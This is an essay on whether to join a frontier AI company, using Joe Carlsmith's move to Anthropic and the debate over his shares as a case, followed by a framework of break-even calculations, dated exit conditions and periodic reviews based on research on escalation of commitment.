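Before moving to Anthropic, Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. His new job was to help write Claude's constitution, or model spec, which describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about. He said he wasn't sure the decision was right, but that the job was plausible enough to be worth trying.

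Carlsmith starts with an objection to this particular job. If most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, better instructions won't help much. Anyone can write a rule against taking over the world, but the hard part is building a model that follows it. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, and his two replies weaken it without removing it. The first is that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, as King Midas was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for. The second is that a lot of behaviour may fall somewhere between clear obedience and clear disobedience.

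### His replies to the general objections

The broadest objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good, because it intensifies the race and may itself build an AI that destroys humanity. Carlsmith tentatively thinks it does more good than harm. It can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and argue for regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He notes that this thought experiment leaves out what Anthropic's staff would do instead, which might be better. He is also wary of hoping that the company will do the right thing when that would require a great sacrifice. He leaves the question open but argues that it needn't settle his choice, because someone can do good work inside a harmful institution. He accepts that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so anyone who claims to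 be an exception has to show why.

Others object that the most important task is to restrain AI development, and that people can do this better from outside AI companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he thinks someone also has to work out how to make AI safe, since many proposed pauses are meant to allow time for that work. He also says companies can support restraint themselves, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. This is a good rebuttal to the claim that everybody should work outside AI companies, but it doesn't show that he should join one. He deliberately doesn't explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, so readers can't check the part of the decision he was most uncertain about.

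Carlsmith considers the concentration of talent at Anthropic a real concern. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI safety, which may encourage them to think alike and discourage them from criticising it. If the company fails, many of them fail with it. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet", because the job he wants is better at Anthropic than elsewhere. He also sees some benefit in having more colleagues who share his focus.

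He took more precautions about his freedom to speak. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would have to approve writing about his work there, but that he could publish anything else if he made clear that he was speaking only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated about what he planned to write on AI. He expected that some informal pressure would remain and that he would be busy, and he accepted both. But if he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. This objection is the only one of the six for which he describes a specific finding that would count strongly in favour of leaving.

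His reply is weaker on the danger that the company will change his views. He had published his main opinions about AI before he joined, so he and others can compare them with his later ones. He also plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. But he won't promise to resist every argument that moves him closer to his colleagues, because some of those arguments may be right. On money, he intends to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He accepts that some risk of bias remains, but doesn't say how he would notice if it were growing.

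The last objection is that a respected safety researcher who joins will make people trust the company too much. Carlsmith answers this partly by listing his disagreements with Anthropic in the post. For example, he thinks its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements was bad, and he suspects he would push harder for regulation than it does. He still means to signal some approval, since he feels more comfortable working there than at some of its competitors. Careful readers of the post will understand how limited his approval is, but most people who hear that he works at Anthropic won't read it.

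### Joining despite a double-digit risk

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future in the "double-digit" range, meaning at least 10%. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he has found amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to do what these companies are trying to do.

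He reasons from these beliefs to the job in roughly this way:

1. The medical, economic and other direct benefits of superintelligence don't justify the present risk of building it.
2. The only viable reason to build it is that someone else will otherwise do so.
3. A worldwide agreement could remove that reason, but there isn't one yet, and some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does.
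4. Until there is an agreement, the world is probably better off with Anthropic in the race than without it.
5. Even if that is wrong, his own work at Anthropic may still do good.
6. The job is therefore worth trying, and if it proves to be a mistake he hopes to admit it and leave.

These beliefs are consistent. A high risk doesn't settle whether to join, because one person's choice hardly changes it. Suppose the risk is 20% if Carlsmith declines and 19.999% if he joins. Joining would then be better for the world, even though the companies' work would still be intolerably dangerous. Critics therefore have to dispute particular steps in his argument, or argue that some work is wrong even if it slightly reduces the risk.

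Mowshowitz takes the second approach. In one heading, he calls building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", which means wrong regardless of the consequences. Carlsmith acknowledges that a job could have good effects and still be wrong to take. His main answer is a strong intuition that some people he knows, such as Hubinger, are right to do safety work at AI companies. The intuition may be correct, but people tend to judge their friends' choices kindly, and he was about to make the same choice himself.

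Carlsmith's view that competitors would go ahead anyway also supports his claim that Anthropic shouldn't shut down on its own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a less drastic option, in which a company would stop training more capable models, move the affected staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. A competitor that refused to stop would gain only a limited lead, so its refusal isn't a good reason to reject the idea. The pause could still harm the company, and Irving points out that companies aren't used to acting on the kind of ambiguous evidence they would need to use to decide whether to resume. But Carlsmith's argument against a unilateral shutdown doesn't rule out a temporary pause.

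Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that people who build superintelligence because they can't stop others from doing so have an even greater duty to change the situation. He directs this objection at Anthropic's leaders, though he isn't certain what is right in such dire circumstances. Applied to Carlsmith, the argument would require him to push hard for a worldwide agreement while he works on the constitution. Carlsmith supports such an agreement and hopes to do his part, but says it isn't his current focus.

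Greg Colbourn made a similar point in the comments on Carlsmith's post, where he thought Carlsmith could have a large impact as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator working for a treaty. This challenges the inference from "my work may do good" to "the job is worth trying", because a useful job can still be worse than the alternative. Carlsmith chose not to publish his comparison, so the objection remains unanswered.

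Colbourn also wrote that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of tying himself in knots to excuse something he already knew was unconscionable. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections and replies were. Chappell is right that a long list of drawbacks doesn't show which side is stronger. Colbourn's suggestion about the treaty is more useful than his accusation, because Carlsmith could answer the suggestion by comparing two jobs but can't easily disprove a claim about what he already knows.

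### The argument about shares

Other readers discussed Anthropic's shares, and one asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting any. The commenter argued that someone whose work might show that a model is too dangerous to train further or release should first make sure that saying so wouldn't cost them a fortune.

An Anthropic employee who held shares in the company answered before Carlsmith did. He said he hardly ever thought about his shares when he argued inside the company for commercially costly decisions. Another reader pointed out that people can't observe everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him, but thought his social circle and his secure, high-status job biased him far more than his shares did. This may be true, but it is a poor defence of keeping the shares, since he could give them up much more easily than he could give up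 his friends.

Others debated how refusing shares would affect an employee's credibility. An employee who owns none is more believable when they tell the public that the company is safe. One reader suggested that a shareholder might be more persuasive inside the company, because they could tell colleagues that caution would cost them money too.

Carlsmith replied that he had covered the conflict of interest in his post, but that the comment was a good nudge to take it more seriously. He agreed that the conflict could bias his judgement and said it could also give him a plain reason to act against the public interest, especially if Anthropic ever had to decide whether to drop out of the race. Refusing the shares would largely solve this, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

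He then explained why he was reluctant to refuse the shares. They could be worth enough to fund large donations, and they would give him security, freedom to choose later jobs, and money to help his family or perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that he cared about his own interests as well as other people's. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety researchers felt pressure to refuse shares, which are a large part of their pay, talented people might choose capabilities work instead.

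He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about it, and talk to colleagues and friends once he started the job. He might give the shares up later if he changed his mind or his role changed. He admitted that he would have the conflict in the meantime, because he would lose the shares if he left too early.

In response to the criticism, Carlsmith stated the problem more sharply than he had in the post and revealed personal reasons he hadn't mentioned there. But his plan stayed the same, and he named no date or event that would make him reconsider. Some of the colleagues he planned to consult would also own shares in the company, and his own holding might become harder to give up as it grew.

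### Persistence or rationalisation

A person who has considered the objections and rightly kept their plan can look just like someone who has found clever excuses for it. Carlsmith's frankness doesn't show which he is. Kunda argues that motivated reasoning requires a convincing case, and a candid list of objections can help someone build one. An automated review that a reader posted under Carlsmith's post praised its openness but criticised him for saying little about how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to the same justification for joining companies they consider dangerous.

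Evidence is useful here only if people with sound reasons and people who are rationalising would produce it at different rates. Suppose that 80% of people with sound reasons would publish a post this candid, and so would 60% of rationalisers. An observer who started at 50% should then put the chance that the writer's reasons are sound at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Suppose also that 20% of people with sound reasons would refuse the shares, compared with 5% of rationalisers. If he had refused them, the same calculation would have moved the observer from 50% to 80%. His decision to accept them lowers it only from 50% to 46%, because most people in both groups would accept. These percentages are invented, but they show why a costly action can be more informative than a careful explanation, and why failing to take one may reveal little.

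By his own account, Bengio protected his work by believing that the danger was distant. Carlsmith can't be making that mistake, because he says the danger is enormous. If Carlsmith is rationalising, he is more likely to be wrong about his own usefulness, about how Anthropic compares with its competitors, or about his willingness to leave. A critic would do better to question those beliefs than to repeat that AI is dangerous.

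It also matters whether the conclusion changes when a reason fails. Carlsmith writes that if the constitution doesn't suit him, he might do other work at Anthropic, and that if the company is harmful on balance, his own job could still be good. Each fallback is reasonable, but together they make it hard to see what discovery would lead him to leave, apart from losing his freedom to write or finding a better job elsewhere. He thinks a better job is the most likely reason he would leave.

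Michael Dickens, another commenter, asked under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith had said this might one day be necessary, but he didn't specify any conditions in the post. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had given a personal answer to a similar question. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, for example whether other companies would follow. An employee who reasons this way can always conclude that a pause would achieve too little, so outsiders would struggle to tell good political judgement from an excuse.

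The same tests apply to critics. A person who has publicly told others to quit would be embarrassed to learn that safety teams had prevented a disaster. Critics who always answer "No" should also be able to describe what would change their minds, such as a company that accepted a large loss to stop training a model when its own safety staff asked it to.

Carlsmith has at least done the work he joined to do. *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, about two months after he started, lists him as one of two lead authors. He was therefore right to expect influence over the document, and its preface says that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that the document makes a catastrophe less likely, and the objection that a dangerous model would ignore it still applies.

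In March 2026 he gave a talk at Yale Law School about writing such documents and said he was speaking only for himself. This suggests he could still speak in public, but his condition was about how much he could write and on what subjects, and one talk can't show that. He doesn't appear to have published a later judgement on whether joining was right.

In the original post he also mentioned complaints that Anthropic's staff think alike and are overconfident that the company will put safety first when doing so is costly. He couldn't judge this from outside and planned to form a view after he joined. If he published it, readers could compare it with what he wrote before he had colleagues and shares that might influence him.

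## Turning the findings into a decision

After the premortems and the exchange with critics, a candidate may have twenty findings but no decision. Carlsmith replied to his objections one at a time and never published how they added up. To decide, a candidate can sort the findings, put rough numbers on the serious ones, and write down what would later make them quit.

### Sorting the findings

Each finding is a reason to abandon the plan, a problem the candidate can fix before signing, a risk they can watch for, or a drawback they accept. Wharton Executive Education (2023) describes a project team that similarly divided its problems into those that would end the project and those it could plan around.

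A finding rules out the plan if it is reason enough to decline and nobody will fix the problem before the deadline. For example, an engineer who thinks it is wrong to make models more capable, and learns that half the job is doing that, can decline without further analysis.

Other findings are fixable. For example, if the training team could misuse a set of safety tests, the company can forbid this in the contract. A problem counts as fixed only once the fix is in place, so a recruiter's promise to look into it isn't enough.

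The candidate can watch for failures that may never happen, such as a good manager leaving, but each one needs a written exit condition, because "I'll keep an eye on it" doesn't commit them to anything. The last group is drawbacks for the candidate, such as a lonely move or slow approval of publications. Harm to strangers belongs in the comparison with the alternative job, not in this group.

The hardest items should come first, though it is tempting to start with the easy ones. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* recounts Duke's advice that someone who wants a monkey to juggle on a pedestal should train the monkey first, because the pedestal is useless if the monkey can't learn. For someone hired to test models, the hard question is whether anyone at the company will hold back a model that fails. They should find that out before they spend a week negotiating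 a start date.

### A break-even rule

Suppose the job does an amount of good B if it goes well and an amount of harm H if it goes badly, and q is the probability that it goes badly. The best alternative is worth A, in the same units. The expected value of joining is

(1 − q)B − qH.

This is greater than A only while

q < (B − A) / (B + H).

With B = 10, A = 4 and H = 30, the limit is 6/40, or 15%. With H = 10, it is 6/20, or 30%. A premortem that raises q from 10% to 20% reverses the choice when H = 30 but not when H = 10.

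| Chance that the job does harm | Value of joining if H = 30 | Value of joining if H = 10 | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | 4 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones. People who argue about such jobs mostly disagree about q and H, so a candidate can try their critics' estimates as well as their own. If the answer stays the same, that disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If it changes, the candidate knows which number to investigate.

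A premortem can't supply q, so the candidate needs a starting figure from elsewhere, such as the share of the team's former members whom the company moved to product work. The candidate can then adjust that figure for what the premortem revealed. Small risks also add up. If there are four independent ways of doing harm, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 18.5%, which is over the 15% limit.

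H is an average over everything that could go wrong, so an unlikely disaster can dominate it. Suppose that if the job goes badly, there is a 99% chance of a harm of 10 and a 1% chance of a harm of 3,000. The average is then 39.9, and the limit falls from 30% to 12%.

The alternative job has risks too, and the premortem on declining the frontier AI role helps to estimate them. A nonprofit job with an 80% chance of doing 5.5 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 2 units of harm has an expected value of 4 units, not 5.5.

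People who believe such work is wrong in itself reject this rule. 80,000 Hours notes that some people think it is never acceptable to help accelerate AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. For them, the acceleration is enough to reject the career plan at the sorting stage, whatever the value of B.

Others would accept the comparison but require more than a slight advantage. In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that people shouldn't impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". One way to move towards this standard is to require joining to beat the alternative by a margin M, which lowers the limit to (B − A − M) / (B + H). With H = 30 and a margin of 3, the limit is 7.5%, so even the original 10% is too high. But a margin meets only part of Saunders's standard, because a candidate who has guessed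 q and H doesn't have overwhelming evidence.

### Easy fixes

The main danger at this stage is that easy fixes restore a candidate's confidence without lowering the risk, as may have happened in the trial with the lockdown plan. Suppose a candidate raises q from 10% to 20% after the premortem. They then decide to ask for a written rule about the tests, save six months' pay, and call a friend outside the company every month. They feel better and lower q to 12%.

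With H = 30, the decision is to join under the first estimate, decline under the second and join under the third. The fixes have therefore determined the decision, but none of them has made the training team less likely to use the tests.

The savings may still help by reducing H, if they let the candidate leave after six months of harmful work instead of three years. A fall in H from 30 to 20 raises the limit from 15% to 20%. If the company also signs the rule and this lowers q to 16%, joining becomes the better choice. The candidate should therefore write beside each fix which quantity it changes, by how much, and whether the fix is in place yet.

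Before asking the company anything, the candidate can also write down the finding that would change their answer. Someone inclined to join might write, "I'll decline if the training team can use the tests and the company won't agree in writing to forbid it." Someone inclined to decline would write down a finding that would make them accept. If the finding turns up and the candidate now thinks it doesn't matter, they should show what they wrote to the judge who read the critics' exchange.

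They can then compare the probabilities they wrote before the premortem, after it, and after the fixes. The third should be lower than the second only by as much as the completed fixes reduce the risk. In the example with four 5% risks, a signed rule that cuts one of them to 3% reduces the total from 18.5% to 16.8%, so a new estimate of 12% would be too low. This check works best with probabilities of specific events, such as "the training team will use my tests within a year", because "the job will do harm" is too vague to check later.

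### Exit conditions

An exit condition is an observable event, chosen in advance and given a date, that will lead an employee to leave or reopen the decision. Duke calls such limits "kill criteria" in her book *Quit*. According to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, she advises setting them before the emotions of the moment take over and including both a state and a date. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* reports that she also calls them "unlesses", because the person stops unless certain things happen by a certain time.

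| Weak condition | What is wrong with it | Better condition |
|---|---|---|
| I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety | Nobody can observe this | If the company releases a model before my team finishes the tests its own policy requires, I'll give notice within 30 days |
| I'll leave if my job drifts | It has no measure and no date | If safety work fills less than half my hours between January and June, I'll give notice on 1 July |
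| I'll leave if the training team secretly uses my tests | I might never find out | Unless the head of training confirms in writing by 1 March that the team can't use them, I'll reopen the decision |
| I'll leave if one of our models causes a disaster | It comes too late | If a model breaks into an outside system and the company hasn't explained how within 60 days, I'll reopen the decision |

Alex Turner's resignation shows why the event has to be one the employee will hear about. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page alternative, which the chief executive sent to senior policy staff, who never got back to him. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he learned Google had signed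 from a group on the messaging app Signal, because the company never announced the deal internally. He left on 9 June 2026.

Turner doesn't say whether he had decided beforehand to leave if Google signed. An employee who had decided this but wasn't in the Signal group could have kept working without knowing that Google had signed. An "unless" condition avoids this problem because the employee acts if the company says nothing.

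Resigning also has a drawback for anyone who hopes to change the company. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* calls it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy", since people who leave lose their bargaining power with the employer. A condition can therefore have two dates, one for raising the objection with a named manager and a later one for leaving if nothing has changed. The second date matters because objections alone can fail. Turner raised objections for months and, by his account, won no binding concessions.

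Employees could also publish their conditions. In *When would you leave Anthropic*, lovkush describes suggesting this to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a party. The researcher expected people to copy a standard statement that had no consequences, but seemed to agree that a private conversation every six months about whether to stay would be useful. lovkush admits to remembering the evening badly. Turner wants public pledges to be binding, and argues that when people stay after their employer crosses their line, their next commitment is worth less. A candidate who doesn't want to publish their conditions can give them to a friend outside the company.

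None of this helps an employee who can't afford to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at these companies to have money and friends outside them, and to keep asking whether they could still change jobs. A reader of Holly Elmore's post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests living on much less than the salary, and distinguishes "yellow lines", at which an employee would seriously reconsider, from "red lines", at which they would leave.

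Someone who declines the job can set conditions too, such as "If by 1 September the nonprofit hasn't tested a single model before its release, I'll apply to the company again."

### Whether limits set in advance work

One of Duke's examples comes from the Everest expedition in Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air*. The climbers had a turnaround time, after which they were supposed to head down wherever they were. According to Top Traders Unplugged's *Pro Poker Player Annie Duke on When to Quit*, the leader, Rob Hall, estimated at almost 11:30 in the morning that the summit was about three hours away. Three climbers realised that they would arrive well after the turnaround time and went back to camp. Hall carried on, and died along with another climber. They all had the same limit, so setting one was not enough to make everyone turn back.

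Exit conditions guard against escalation of commitment. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment suggested that people persist with a failing course most when they chose it themselves, but replications have had uneven results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one mixed outcome and one failure, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

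*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets in advance and change policy if results fell short, which is close to an exit condition. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge people by how they decided rather than by the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records one attempt to replicate the study, which failed. That attempt examined how people were held accountable, so it casts doubt on the last remedy but doesn't show whether minimum targets work.

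*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) is less encouraging about conditions people write for themselves. In its experiment, senior executives decided whether to stop selling a failing new product. Those who had committed to their own rules at launch did little better than those without rules. Two methods worked better: committing executives to a rule they were given in advance, and having someone new make the decision. Neither completely removed the bias toward keeping the product. A candidate can adapt both methods by asking a critic to set the thresholds and a friend to judge whether events have crossed them. For the friend, Duke recommends "someone who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings".

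The wording of a condition may also matter. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) gave 183 people in Hamburg a general-knowledge quiz. Participants chose one of three strategies for answering, justified their choice in writing, and in some groups repeated a plan to themselves. Halfway through, they began to see either mostly good or mostly bad results. They then received a disappointing report on the earlier questions and could keep their strategy or switch.

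| What participants planned | Switched when recent results were bad | Switched when recent results were good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| To use only the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| To switch if feedback was disappointing | 58% | 57% |
| To think about how things had been going if feedback was disappointing | 70% | 35% |

People who had planned to switch did so at about the same rate whatever had happened recently, while good news swayed those who had planned to think. In a second study, 48 people imagined commuting by a method that kept making them late. When they had only 5.5 seconds to answer, those who had planned to switch rated their likelihood of changing methods at 6.67 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for those who had planned to think. Without the time limit, the two groups gave almost the same ratings.

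These were small groups with little at stake, and the quiz strategies made no real difference to anyone's score, so the experiments show which plans people follow but not which are wise. The difference is still useful for exit conditions. A promise to "reopen the decision" lets an employee consider later good news, which is right if the news is relevant to the problem. But a recent promotion may also reassure the employee, even if it has nothing to do with the problem. If no later good news should change the response to an event, the condition should say "leave".

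Limits can even backfire when people only just miss them. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) asked MBA students whether to continue a car-parts product whose market share had fallen to 23.75%. Of those told that it needed at least 25%, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. The students with a minimum saw the result as less bad and the goal as more attainable. The difference was not statistically significant among students who had approved the launch themselves. But among newcomers, 68.8% continued with the minimum and 35.5% without it, so a fresh judge isn't a complete safeguard either.

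Someone who has promised to leave if safety work fills less than half their hours may decide that 47% is close enough, and so may the friend who is judging. They can agree at the start that anything below half counts as a miss. The friend should also ask whether the job is doing any good, because an employee can spend more than half their time on safety work that nobody uses.

### When to repeat the exercise

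Duke advises people to redo the comparison of costs and benefits at set intervals. Six months, the interval lovkush and the researcher discussed, is reasonable. Some events should prompt a new premortem sooner.

A change of role is the most obvious reason to revisit the decision, because it can affect how much good or harm the job might do and how likely each is. The employee should treat the new role as a new offer and compare it with the other jobs they could get now.

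A new generation of models can change the answer even if the employee's work stays the same. A shortened test does more damage when the model is more capable, so H rises. With B = 10, A = 4 and q = 12%, joining is better when H is 30, because the limit on q is 15%. If H rises to 50, the limit falls to 10% and the alternative is better.

A revised safety policy can give early warning. On 4 February 2025, Google announced new AI principles that no longer prohibited weapons and surveillance work. Turner pointed out in an internal channel that the chief executive was still saying the principles hadn't changed, but Turner stayed for another 16 months. An employee who reconsidered working there at that point might also have stayed, but would have had time to write a condition about military contracts before the Pentagon began pressing AI companies in 2026.

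An employee whose shares will vest soon has a strong reason to put off any difficult decision until they do. It helps to do the exercise two or three months before the vesting date and ask, "Would I stay if the shares had vested yesterday?" If the answer is no, the employee is staying for the money and should say so, then consider what harm their work might do while they wait. They should repeat the exercise just after the date, when they would give up the least money by leaving.

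Each review is also a chance to weaken the conditions. An employee who has spent 45% of their time on safety work might lower the threshold from 50% to 40% and give a sensible reason. They should keep every dated version, show each change to the friend who holds the original, and never alter a condition once the event it describes has begun.
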